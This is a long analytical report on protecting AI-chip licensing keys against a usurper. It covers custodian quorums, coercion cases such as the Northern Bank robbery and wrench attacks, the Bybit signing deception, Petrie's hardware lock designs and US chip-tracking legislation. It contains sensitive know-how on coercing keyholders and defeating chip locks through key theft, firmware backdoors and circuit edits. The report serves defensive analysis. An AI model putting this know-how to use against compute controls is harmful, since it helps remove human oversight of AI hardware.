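Ólafur Guðmundsson, one of the officers, said that the specification assumes a 5% dishonesty rate among custodians and requires the chance of a successful conspiracy to be below one in a million (Internet Society, 2015).

Suppose, then, that each of a facility's seven officers would agree to help a usurper with probability 5%, independently of the others. A quorum of three fails if at least three would agree. The easiest way to find that probability is to subtract the chances that none, one or two would:

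1 − 0.95⁷ − (7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶) − (21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.0038

The chance that three or more would agree is about 0.38%, or one in 266. The chance that five or more would agree is about 0.0006%, about 600 times smaller. On these figures, raising the quorum from three to five looks well worthwhile.

Splitting a key among custodians looks much less protective if the usurper can also seize the key. Suppose that theft, coercion or some other kind of seizure would succeed with probability 2%. That number is invented, and nobody has data for a good one. If recruitment would work with probability *r* and seizure with probability *s*, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*).

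| Arrangement | Recruitment | Seizure | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 0.38% | 2% | 2.4% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 3-of-7, better protected against seizure | 0.38% | 1% | 1.4% |

The larger quorum reduces only the recruitment term, so the total never falls below 2%, even if all seven officers have to agree. Halving the chance of seizure would lower the total more than any increase in the quorum. If the chance of seizure were 0.01%, enlarging the quorum would be the better choice, but the boxes and safes at El Segundo give little reason to assume a number that low.

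The recruitment figure could be too high, because it is only the chance that enough willing officers exist. The usurper still has to find them, and every approach to an honest officer could expose the plot. The figure could also be too low, because there are two facilities with different officers, and the usurper needs only one facility. The chance that at least one facility has three willing officers is about 0.75%.

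A larger quorum is also harder to assemble. If each of the seven officers had a 70% chance of being able to travel to a given ceremony (another invented figure), a quorum of three would fail to assemble about 3% of the time, and a quorum of five about 35% of the time. Each failure pushes staff towards couriers and drills. In February 2020 the organisers found three officers who could stay on while the locksmith worked, too few for a quorum of five. Davies told his audience that spreading people around the world to prevent collusion was "basically your worst enemy" in a pandemic. A stricter quorum could therefore lead staff to use the key more often without any officers in the room.

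### Where independence fails

One in 266 is much higher than one in a million. The chance would be as low as one in a million only if the conspirators also needed other people, such as those who can open the safes. If they needed three more particular people, each with the same independent 5% chance of agreeing, the figure would fall to about one in two million. Two more wouldn't be enough. But many of these people work for the same organisation under the same managers, so an order from the top could move all of them together. The chance of all three agreeing would then be closer to one.

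ICANN avoids this problem among the officers by choosing people from separate organisations, so that no employer can give three of them the same order. But it can't stop them from acting for the same reasons, because they belong to one technical community, they rely on ICANN for most of what they know about an emergency, and both facilities are in one country, under one government.

Even a small correlation between the officers' decisions matters a lot. Suppose each officer still has a 5% chance of agreeing, but one time in a hundred something happens that would persuade all seven, such as a convincing claim that the request is lawful. The rest of the time they decide independently, at about 4% each. The chance that three or more would agree rises from 0.38% to 1.2%. The chance that five or more would agree rises from 0.0006% to 1.0%, an increase of over 1,600 times. Requiring five officers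 instead of three therefore adds almost no protection.

The closest real example of this is from April 2020, when four officers, chosen for their independence, handed over their credentials for the same ceremony. The organisation that wanted to use the key had given all four the same good reason to do so.

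## Coercing or deceiving the keyholders

Threats to their families might also have made ICANN's officers hand over their credentials, even officers who would never willingly join a plot. A quorum protects against dishonest custodians, but an honest custodian can still be frightened into using their card.

### Two keys in Belfast

Banks have long faced this problem. In 2004 the basement vault at Northern Bank's Belfast headquarters needed two keyholders, one managerial and one supervisory. On Monday 20 December they were Kevin McMullan and a junior colleague, Chris Ward, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank official tells of threats to kill wife*.

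At ten o'clock the night before, three masked men forced their way into Ward's family home. Two stayed with his relatives for more than 24 hours, and the gang took Ward to McMullan's house in County Down. Other members had got in there by posing as police officers and pretending that a relative had died in a car crash. Detectives told reporters that they put a gun to McMullan's head, tied him up and took his wife away (Taipei Times, 2004). McMullan later testified that they had threatened to shoot her if anything went wrong.

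The two officials arrived at noon and worked through the afternoon among their colleagues, with no gunman beside them. On the gang's instructions, they sent the other staff home early. Shortly after six, Ward carried out a bag containing more than £1 million and gave it to a man in a hat and scarf. Detectives thought this might have been a test of whether the police were watching. The officials then told the security guards they were moving rubbish and wheeled crates of cash to the loading bay, where a van collected them in two loads. RTÉ's *Police 'miss raiders by minutes'* reports that police reached the building moments after the van left for the last time.

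The gang took £26.5 million, about £22 million of it in Northern Bank's own banknotes. The bank then replaced its notes with new ones, much as an issuing authority would replace a stolen key.

Both keyholders were present and used their keys, so the robbery complied with the dual-control rule. The second key still made the robbery harder, because the gang had to seize a second household. Police said the gang had more than ten members, or at least five for each keyholder. The assumption of one enforcer per custodian for the 3-of-7 safe therefore looks too low for ordinary criminals.

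### A keyholder on trial

Police arrested Ward in November 2005, and prosecutors argued that he had been the gang's inside man. They alleged that he had changed the rota at the last minute to put himself on duty as a keyholder (The Irish Times, *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears*). They also found it significant that the gang had left Ward and McMullan alone together after taking McMullan's wife away (The Irish Times, *Court hears of duty rota swap before bank robbery*). Ward said he had been a hostage acting under duress. His solicitor told the magazine Village that the only evidence against him was that he worked at the bank and had moved the money to the van (*'No evidence' against final man accused of Northern Bank robbery*).

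Helping to move the money didn't prove guilt, since an innocent man whose family was at gunpoint would have done the same, and McMullan had helped too. The case therefore depended on what had happened before the gang arrived. McMullan insisted that he hadn't known Ward was the other keyholder until the kidnappers brought Ward to the house, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seized banker denies knowing keyholder rota*. If so, the gang knew more about the rota than McMullan did, but that doesn't show who told them.

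The rota evidence failed during the trial, when prosecutors accepted that a chance decision by management had put Ward on that shift. They offered no further evidence, and the judge found him not guilty in October 2008 (The Irish Times, *Northern Bank robbery case collapses in Belfast*). No court has convicted anyone of the robbery itself.

Going by that verdict, no keyholder is known to have helped willingly. But the verdict took almost four years to reach, in a case with security footage and dozens of detectives. A usurper could exploit this difficulty by staging a kidnapping with a willing custodian, who would then have a defence that prosecutors struggle to disprove. Fear of prison is one reason custodians are hard to recruit, and a staged kidnapping would reduce that fear. An honest custodian who really was taken hostage might spend years as a suspect.

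### What the wrench-attack figures cover

Cryptocurrency provides many more cases, because people often keep valuable private keys at home and transfers are hard to reverse. Security specialists call a violent attempt to get these keys a "wrench attack", after a webcomic in which people use a $5 wrench to get past encryption that would be very expensive to break.

Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, examined 105 attacks that news outlets reported between 2014 and October 2023. The attackers succeeded in 70 and failed in 29, and the reports didn't give the outcome of the other six. Groups attacked about 87% of the victims. Attacks typically failed because the wallet was empty, the victim handed over false credentials or the victim refused. The researchers also interviewed ten victims and experts, and found no sign that experience or awareness of security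 kept people from becoming victims.

The blockchain security company CertiK counted 72 verified attacks in 2025, up 75% on 2024 (*2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*). It counted another 52 in the first half of 2026, 33 of them in France, compared with 39 in the same months of 2025 (*Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks*, 2026). Attackers increasingly target the holder's relatives or acquaintances, as the Belfast gang did. The analysis firm Chainalysis found that such cases made up 25% to 30% of the total by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021, as reported in The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026).

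Chainalysis also found that the share of attempts that ended in a payment fell from 67% in 2024 to 49% in 2025 and 26% in the first half of 2026. It attributes the fall to a wave of indiscriminate attacks in France, which has displaced earlier attacks by people who had researched their victims. Anyone planning to seize a government would presumably research their targets, so the 2024 figure is probably the better guide.

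All of these counts come from a biased sample. Victims had reported only two of the 11 attacks described in interviews by Ordekian and colleagues, and those who didn't report often feared drawing more attackers. The French interior minister counted 77 incidents in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as CertiK could verify. The success rate could be too high or too low, since some families pay quietly and some people don't bother to report failed attempts.

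The counts also don't separate people who could transfer the money alone from people who needed a co-signer. They are good evidence that violence works on individuals, but they can't measure how much a quorum reduces its chance of success.

### How many enforcers a quorum takes

To coerce a quorum, a gang has to find the custodians, hold them all at the same time and stop anyone from raising the alarm until the device has signed. If it seizes one custodian on Monday and another on Thursday, it has to keep the first hidden for three days or release that custodian and hope they tell no one.

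The number of enforcers depends mostly on how many places they have to control. At the Belfast rate of five people per household, coercing three custodians at home would take about 15 enforcers, and coercing five would take about 25. But one team might be enough if the custodians have already gathered for a ceremony and the team can get past the guards. These estimates are rough because they rest on a single robbery.

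| Where the custodians are | Criminal gang | Government with obedient police |
|---|---|---|
| Three at home | About 15 | 0 to 2 |
| Five at home | About 25 | 0 to 2 |
| Three at one ceremony | About 5 | 0 to 2 |

A larger quorum also gives the gang more people to keep quiet. Suppose each captive independently has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of warning somebody. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, with three captives, and 41% with five. So raising the quorum helps against a gang that takes keyholders captive, though not against burglars who only want the cards.

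On these numbers an outsider would need to recruit only three custodians, compared with 15 enforcers, but the two aren't equally hard to find. ICANN chooses its officers for their integrity, whereas the organisers of wrench attacks often hire young men through messaging apps for a fixed fee, according to CertiK, and sometimes force them to take part by threatening them or their relatives. Fifteen hired thugs may be easier to get than one corrupt engineer, though they might also give the plan away.

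A government already employs the enforcers. Police officers who bring in a custodian for questioning can believe they're making an ordinary arrest, so they don't count as recruits to the plot. Only the people who make the demand and take the custodian to the hardware security module (HSM) need to know more, and a head of state may already have two people who would do that. Five of the attacks that Ordekian and colleagues collected involved corrupt police, who took victims to police stations and extorted cryptocurrency with false reports and accusations. The Belfast gang posed as police so that people would open the door, but a government can send real officers.

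The zeros assume that the officers don't work out what they are doing. If police arrested several well-known custodians on the same night, each custodian could tell the officers why, and news reports might make the reason obvious anyway. The government would then need officers who were willing to continue.

### When the threat is a court order

A government can also threaten custodians lawfully. Part III of the UK's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the police, normally with a judge's permission, order a person to decrypt material the police have lawfully obtained. In special circumstances, they can demand the key itself. Refusing carries up to two years in prison, or five in cases of national security or child indecency. The order can also require secrecy, with up to five years in prison for telling anyone about it, so a custodian who received one might be unable to warn the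 others.

The Act would still apply to the custodians of a split key, because it defines a key to include data that works only in combination with other keys. But it exempts any key that is meant only for making signatures and has never been used for anything else. A private key that signs chip licences should qualify. The key that encrypts its backup might not, and lawyers could argue over whether police who hold the backup can make people decrypt it, since that would reveal the exempt key.

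The police have used the power sparingly. In the year to March 2009 they served 15 of these orders, according to the Chief Surveillance Commissioner's annual report. Eleven people didn't comply, prosecutors charged seven of them, and courts convicted two. In 2010 a court sent a 19-year-old to a young offenders' institution for 16 weeks for refusing to reveal a 50-character password.

These people were mostly suspects in serious investigations and may have preferred a short sentence for silence to a long one for whatever was on the disk. A custodian with nothing to hide has less reason to refuse. But one who realises that the order serves a coup might accept two years in prison, and a usurper who needs a signature this week can't wait for a trial. The order may be most useful before the custodian realises its purpose, because law-abiding people tend to obey judges.

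The exemption for signing keys lasts only as long as the legislature chooses to keep it. Orders like these have little force against someone who lives abroad, but governments can instead serve them on the company that runs the device, which may make the custodians irrelevant.

### Signers who saw the wrong transaction

In February 2025 thieves took $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without threatening anyone. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the biggest cryptocurrency hack in history and that the FBI quickly blamed North Korea.

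Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed several people to approve each transaction, and each signer's private key was in a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen. Investigators hired by Bybit found that the attackers had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose web page the signers used to prepare transactions, and altered the page's code. On 21 February the signers, who included Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, saw what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets. But the message their devices signed replaced the program controlling the wallet, and the attackers then emptied the wallet. Within about two minutes of the theft, they had removed the altered code from Safe's page.

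The hardware wallets worked as intended, in that nobody copied a private key and every signature was genuine. Their screens should have protected against a deceptive web page, but they showed technical data that a person couldn't easily recognise as a change of ownership.

A gang has to threaten each custodian separately, but this attack deceived all the signers with a single altered page. Two more signers would have helped little if they had looked at the same page. Signers would have been much more likely to notice the deception if they had prepared the message with different software or decoded it on a computer independent of Safe. To guard against deception, it matters more that custodians get their information from different sources than that they work for different employers.

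A chip licence could be easier to read than a Bybit transaction. It might contain little more than a list of chips, an amount of computation and an expiry date, which would fit on a small screen. The custodians would still need some way to know who has the chips and what they are for. If the company head supplies that information, the custodians can be wrong about it even when the screen displays the licence accurately.

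### Custodians who can't be forced

The most direct defence is a duress code, a second PIN that looks normal but secretly raises an alarm, blocks the device or opens a decoy. Decoys work best when the attacker can't check the result. Anyone with the public key can check a signature in a moment, so a device that produced a false one would expose the custodian while the attacker was still in the room. A silent alarm avoids this, but somebody has to answer it, and if the attacker is acting for a head of state, that may be the police who arrested the custodian. Even a well-designed code depends on the custodian's willingness to use it. The two Belfast officials spent a whole afternoon among colleagues but didn't tell anyone, because the gang was holding their families.

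Keeping the custodians' names secret would at least make them harder for a gang to find. But anyone who pays them, books their flights or renews their cards could leak the list. French prosecutors suspect a tax official of selling files on wealthy cryptocurrency holders, including their addresses and holdings, and Chainalysis considers that breach the most likely cause of the recent attacks. A government could get such files without buying them. Secrecy also conflicts with ICANN's use of its officers as public witnesses.

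Custodians in different countries are much harder for one government to arrest. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026), a study of security failures in cryptocurrency, recommends separating key material across people and locations, along with policies for handling coercion. The separation has to last while the key is in use. If the custodians fly to one building for a ceremony, one police force can arrest them all, and if they leave their cards there, as ICANN's officers do, the police can seize the cards while the custodians are abroad. Approving messages from home avoids this, but the custodians then depend on a screen to show them what they are approving, as Bybit's signers did. They could also still be coerced through relatives who live elsewhere, perhaps in the usurper's country.

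It may be better if a custodian really can't do what the attacker wants. Ordekian and colleagues suggest wallets that need several signatures, partly because a victim can then plausibly say the transfer is impossible. But the attacker may not believe it, or may go and get the next signer, as happened in Belfast.

A compulsory delay is harder to get around. In two of the cases that Ordekian and colleagues collected, victims gave in and made the transfer, but the exchange held it for 24 hours, long enough for them to report and stop it. But kidnappers can hold hostages for a day or more. The Belfast gang held Ward's family for about a day, and according to CertiK, kidnappers in Malaysia held a man for four days in April 2026. A longer delay gives others more time to notice that the hostages are missing, but it also holds up every legitimate signature, including urgent ones.

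Both of those victims also had an exchange that would listen to them once they were free. If a government is holding the custodians, someone else outside its reach has to cancel the signature, using a separate way to tell the machines not to accept it.

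## How a licence would lock an AI chip

Cancelling a signature works only if the machines that would accept it receive the cancellation, and someone who has captured the machines can prevent that by unplugging the network cable. Proposals for chip licences avoid this problem by letting the chip run only while it has a current licence. The chip stops when the licence expires, so the issuing authority can shut down captured chips by not renewing their licences.

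*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a lock of this kind in enough detail for its transistors to be counted. Petrie calls it a deadman's switch, like the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go. The chip stops working unless messages keep getting through to it, so a thief would need those messages to keep using it. A chip that ran until it received a stop signal would be more convenient, since it would keep working through a network failure, but nobody could reliably send that signal to stolen chips. A sensible thief would keep them in an unknown place, behind shielding and off the internet.

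Honest owners need licences too, so their chips will also stop if their connection to the issuing authority fails for long enough. Petrie proposes making each licence last long enough, perhaps for days, for someone to restore the connection, and suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback.

### Inside the chip

Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block does some minor job that the chip can't do without, such as part of an addition or sending data left or right. The lock then works like this:

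1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and won't do its job.
2. Each block generates a fresh random number. The chip collects these numbers, and the owner sends them to the issuing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for each number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit, and checks that the licence matches the number it generated.
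5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops, and the owner has to start again with a new random number.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie puts the chance that a new one matches any of 36 trillion earlier licences at about 10⁻²⁵. That is enough licences for a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, to be licensed twice a day for five years. Switching the chip off and on doesn't help a thief, because it resets the allowance to zero.

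The public key is the chip's trust root. Petrie would build it into the circuit during manufacture so that nobody could change it later, although this would also make a stolen private key harder to replace.

All this takes up little space on the chip. A circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate, a whole block has roughly 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the chip's area.

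The other drawbacks are harder to quantify. Chip designers would have to cooperate, the extra blocks could complicate the layout, and a mistake in a block could stop a paying customer's chip. The random numbers also have to leave the data centre, which may worry operators whose sites have no outside connection. Petrie estimates that the numbers total about 10 kilobytes. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the total would be closer to 160 kilobytes, still very little compared with a model's weights.

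### Breaking chips one at a time

Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A thief would gain little by unlocking a dozen, because developers of the most advanced models typically use over 100,000 H100s or similar chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The main opponent in Petrie's threat model is a secret project with perhaps a billion dollars and no government backing. In a more ambitious version of the model, the opponent is a state that holds the chips and doesn't care whether its attempts to unlock them are discovered.

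Petrie argues that thousands of blocks reverse the usual problem in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. To use a chip, the attacker must disable most or all of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. The attacker could use a focused ion beam to cut and rewire the circuits, but most of these machines are too coarse for the tiny features on an AI chip.

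Suppose an attacker has a machine that is precise enough and needs one minute per block (an invented figure, and probably generous to the attacker). Disabling 5,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips means 50 million edits, which would take one machine about 95 years and a hundred machines about a year. A rich state could perhaps afford a hundred machines, but a year is a long time to wait during a coup.

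The arithmetic holds only if each block has to be broken separately. A design mistake would be repeated in every block of every chip, and whoever found it might not need an ion beam. Certification can't be relied on to catch such a mistake, as the YubiKey flaw showed.

Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on one chip. One version replaces the public key with a secret that the block shares with the authority, which would help if someone learned to break public-key cryptography. Another uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and the random number determines which 50 of them a licence must contain. After about 100 licences, enough for five years of roughly monthly renewals, someone who kept every licence would know at most half of the bits. To forge the next licence, they would have to guess about 25 bits, which takes up to 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year if the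 block allows one attempt per second.

O'Gara and colleagues, including Petrie, are less sure that hardware can withstand a state. In a paper that grew out of a workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers, they point out that chip security has mostly protected a chip's user from somebody else, whereas a licensing scheme has to treat the user as a possible attacker with physical access to the chip and unlimited time. They say that resistance to well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, needs more research. An attacker might make the meter undercount, or bypass the mechanism that slows or stops an unlicensed chip.

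The paper also borrows a distinction between attackers who want to avoid discovery and attackers who don't care about it. A usurper whose soldiers are in the data centre doesn't care, so the lock has to hold even after everyone knows it is under attack.

Petrie's design partly addresses this doubt because it uses thousands of blocks, so defeating one meter wouldn't be enough. But the design exists only on paper, so no one can yet test it by attacking a finished chip.

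If the lock held up this well, an outsider might have to find accomplices. Unlocking thousands of chips by hand would take a team of skilled chip engineers, and it would be hard to keep them from wondering whose chips they were. A head of state might already have a laboratory of such engineers, who could be deceived rather than recruited if they believed the hardware had been recovered from smugglers.

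### One key for all of them

A usurper who has the authority's private key doesn't need the engineers. The main version of the security block stores only a public key, so someone who takes a chip apart learns no secret that would help with the next one. But anyone with the private key can sign a licence for every chip that has the matching public key. Petrie lists theft of the private key as a complete bypass of the off-switch, because the thief can make unlimited valid licences. Using ten thousand blocks instead of one wouldn't help, since every block would correctly accept those licences.

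This makes the scheme's security depend almost entirely on the places where the authority keeps and uses its key. Petrie recommends three protections: a quorum of independent parties, hardware security modules (HSMs) with strong physical controls, and different keys for different batches of chips.

The authority would have to sign too many licences for a quorum of three people with smart cards to approve each one. With two licences a day for each block, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. Even with 1,000 blocks per chip and one licence a week for each block, the authority would have to make about 1,650 signatures a second. The three people could turn the key on and let software handle the requests, but an intruder like DigiNotar's could then use the key too.

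The custodians could instead meet once a month to approve a list of chips, and the HSM could sign only for chips on the list. That would be much safer, as long as the HSM itself checked the list. If an ordinary server checked it, anyone who controlled that server could get licences for any chips they wanted, and the custodians would not find out until the next meeting, if at all.

A different kind of quorum would give each party its own key and make the chip require signatures from several of them. Petrie (2024) suggested in an earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, that two-thirds of the approved regulators might have to sign. Each regulator could sign automatically, and a thief would have to break into several organisations, perhaps in several countries. This quorum wouldn't protect against deception if all the regulators relied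 on the same false application, as Bybit's signers all relied on one web page.

If each batch of chips had its own key, a thief who stole one key could unlock only that batch, which would be 5% of the chips if there were 20 equal batches. But if the authority kept all 20 keys in the same room, someone who seized the room would have them all. A usurper may also need only one data centre, and most of its chips might well have come from one or two batches.

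Petrie warns that the chips would stop permanently if someone destroyed every copy of the key, so the authority should keep several encrypted backups in different places. Each backup is another target for a thief, although the thief would also need whatever decrypts it.

The blocks that share a secret with the authority offer some protection, because on a chip with both kinds of block, a thief who had the signing key would also need the secrets for those blocks. But the authority has to keep a list of these secrets, as RSA did with the seeds for its SecurID tokens, and an intruder who reached the signing key might find the list nearby.

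Petrie leaves open who should authorise chips, but mentions national regulators and groups of countries with a treaty as possibilities. Even the most secure key storage may be no obstacle to a usurper who already runs the licensing authority.

A company head may not need to steal anything at first. The lock only turns a chip on or off, so a licence granted for ordinary work would also let the company use its chips for a plot. To stop this, the authority would have to notice the misuse and stop renewing the licences. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular models or approved kinds of work, which would make such misuse harder.

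### Two other designs

New hardware takes years to design, and replacing the chips already in use takes longer. Petrie's 2024 proposal was meant to be quicker. It puts the lock in firmware, the basic software that starts and controls the chip. A manufacturer could then add the lock to existing chips with an update.

In this scheme, a licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week for a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip records the licence number and accepts only higher ones afterwards, so nobody can use a licence twice. The authority can sign licences in advance, which is convenient for honest owners but also makes it possible to stockpile them.

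The design needs a chip that runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer, rejects older versions of that firmware, and has memory that the owner can't alter. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three security features. Petrie thought a rough version of the design might take three months to develop and a sturdier one six months, but conceded that neither would be secure against physical attacks, though an attacker might struggle to repeat those on thousands of chips.

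A thief could also go after a second key, the manufacturer's private key, which signs the firmware. The firmware contains the authority's public key, and the manufacturer's signature protects it from changes. Anyone with the manufacturer's private key could therefore sign firmware that has no lock and never need a licence. Petrie adds that an attacker could get an employee of the manufacturer to insert a back door. That might take one recruit, or none if the usurper runs the manufacturer and has loyal engineers. A mistake in one signed version could also be enough, since chips that haven't had a later update would still accept that version.

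The 2025 design prevents attacks through the firmware by building the key into the circuit, but someone could still tamper with the chip's design or manufacture. To guard against this, Petrie proposes auditing the design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits.

Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple make a more ambitious proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It puts a separate processor next to the AI chip to monitor it, and seals both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could enforce rules about what the chip computes, and several parties could jointly approve changes to those rules. This could catch a company head who uses a valid licence for a plot. But whoever can approve changes to the rules can also approve removing them all.

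| Design | What the lock relies on | What could unlock every chip at once |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | Signed firmware, a bar on older versions, and secure memory | The authority's key, the manufacturer's key, or a flaw in signed firmware |
| Embedded security blocks | Thousands of circuits inside the chip | The authority's key, or a flaw that all the blocks share |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | A monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure | Control over the rules, or a flaw in the processor's software |

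### What exists in December 2026

No major AI chip is known to need licences like these. The closest commercial precedent that O'Gara and colleagues mention is Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain processor features. Many computers also check their firmware's signature when they start, so some parts of such a licensing system are already in use.

The US Congress is now considering location verification, which is easy to confuse with licensing because both involve chips, signatures and export rules. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its own private key. The server uses the delay to calculate how far away the chip could be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres, since the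 signal travels both ways. Using several servers can narrow down the area.

A chip that proves its location this way holds a private key worth stealing. If the owner can copy the key into another device, that device can answer from an approved country while the real chip is somewhere else. The check also only provides information, so a chip in the wrong country keeps running unless it has a lock as well.

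Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, was planning a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, has got much further, but its central requirement covers only tracking.

A House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provision, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require that exported chips have a mechanism for checking whether somebody has diverted them. The mechanism can be hardware, firmware or software, and periodic inspections at the customer's site would also qualify. Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, objects that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming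 can move the evidence first.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review, in a report published on 12 November, that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is a sponsor's account of a private conversation about tracking, so it doesn't show whether Nvidia could, or would, build a licence lock.

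Nvidia's later actions partly support Foster's account. At the end of November, the company announced that specialist AI cloud providers outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for US government audits (Prokerala, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee on 3 December that the software was already deployed, but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Tracking in general seems feasible if Nvidia is about to require it of customers, though the strictest forms might not be.

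The Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the Chip Security Act and two other export bills. Scott's was the last approval needed, and negotiators expected to release the text within days, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 4 December, the Act was not law.

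Even if Congress passes the Act, it would do little to stop a usurper inside the United States. The requirement applies to chips that go abroad, and a tracker in a captured American data centre would correctly report that the chips were where they should be.

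## How long captured equipment stays usable, or stays locked

Suppose the chips in that data centre did need licences. A usurper who captured them could keep using them without anyone who held a licensing key until the current licences ran out. If the chips were already locked when captured, they would be unusable until engineers defeated the lock.

Proposals for chip licences often address theft and smuggling, which play out more slowly than a coup. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, periodic checks with a trusted authority make stolen or smuggled hardware less usable in the long term. A smuggler's customer wants to use the chips for years, so a lock that takes effect after a week is nearly as good as an immediate one. But a coup can be over in less than a week, as in Moscow in August 1991, when one collapsed within three days.

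### What is left on the licence

Imagine that the usurper captures 100,000 chips of the H100's class just after each has received a seven-day licence. Assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the H100's advertised maximum. There are 604,800 seconds in a week, so the chips can do:

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 604,800 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

With a half-day licence, the total falls to about 1.7 × 10²⁴.

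The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The captured chips would pass that threshold in just under three days, whereas a half-day licence would allow only about a sixth of that computation. But the threshold doesn't show how capable a model a usurper could train. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour thresholds of this kind because regulators can measure them objectively, but warn that better training methods keep reducing the computation a capable model needs. Leading developers probably passed 10²⁵ operations in 2023, so a week of training from scratch would probably produce a much worse model than the one already on the company's servers. The usurper would also need skilled staff to set up the training and fix it when it failed, and they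 might ask what it was for.

Running the existing model is easier and probably more useful. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each fragment of text it writes, so one that uses 200 billion parameters at a time needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations per fragment. Chips spend more time waiting for data from memory when writing text than when training. If they therefore do only a tenth as many useful operations per second as in training, they could write 10 million fragments a second, enough for 100,000 copies of the model to write 100 fragments a second each.

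If each copy gets as much done in an hour as a person would, the copies together do about 600 years of one person's full-time work in half a day, and about 8,400 years in seven days. These figures are rough, because the model's size and speed are invented and some jobs don't go faster with more workers. Still, the half-day licence rules out a large training run but leaves plenty of time for hacking or planning.

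Al Ramiah and colleagues also discuss model locking, in which chips encrypt a model's weights so that nobody can run the model elsewhere without approval. They concede that locking doesn't stop the original developer from misusing the model. It wouldn't help here either, since the usurper has captured the approved chips.

### What uses up a licence

In Petrie's design, a "seven-day" licence can last longer than seven days, because the allowance falls with each operation. A chip that does a tenth as many operations uses it up a tenth as fast, so an allowance meant for a week of training could keep those 100,000 copies running for about ten weeks. Under Petrie's firmware design, which counts clock cycles, the same chips would stop after about a week, because cycles pass whether or not the chip is doing useful work. Counting operations makes sense for a regulator who wants to limit the size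 of training runs, but one who fears a seizure should prefer to limit time.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so the usurper can't move the chips somewhere safer. They have to stay switched on where they are, and together with their servers and cooling they draw well over 100 megawatts. If the site's generators failed or ran out of fuel, an engineer at the power company could stop all the chips by cutting the supply. Ordinary faults would also stop some of them. If 1% of the chips had to restart each day, about 93% would still be running after a week.

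The need for electricity doesn't force the usurper to recruit an engineer, because the power stays on as long as the engineer does nothing. But it does give someone outside the building a chance to intervene.

A company head could prepare for a seizure by collecting several licences in a row, which would give the chips weeks of use unless the blocks capped the total. The authority might also keep issuing licences after the seizure. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that renewals could be automatic in normal conditions. If a takeover looked like ordinary work from outside, renewals would continue until somebody told the authority to stop, and the chips would then run until the last licence expired.

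### How short a licence can be

Petrie advises making licences last for days in case the network fails. Chips could still renew more often than that, for example every 12 hours while holding three days' allowance. But frequent renewal wouldn't then help against a seizure, because the usurper would always find at least two and a half days left. The authority needs to limit how much allowance a chip can hold.

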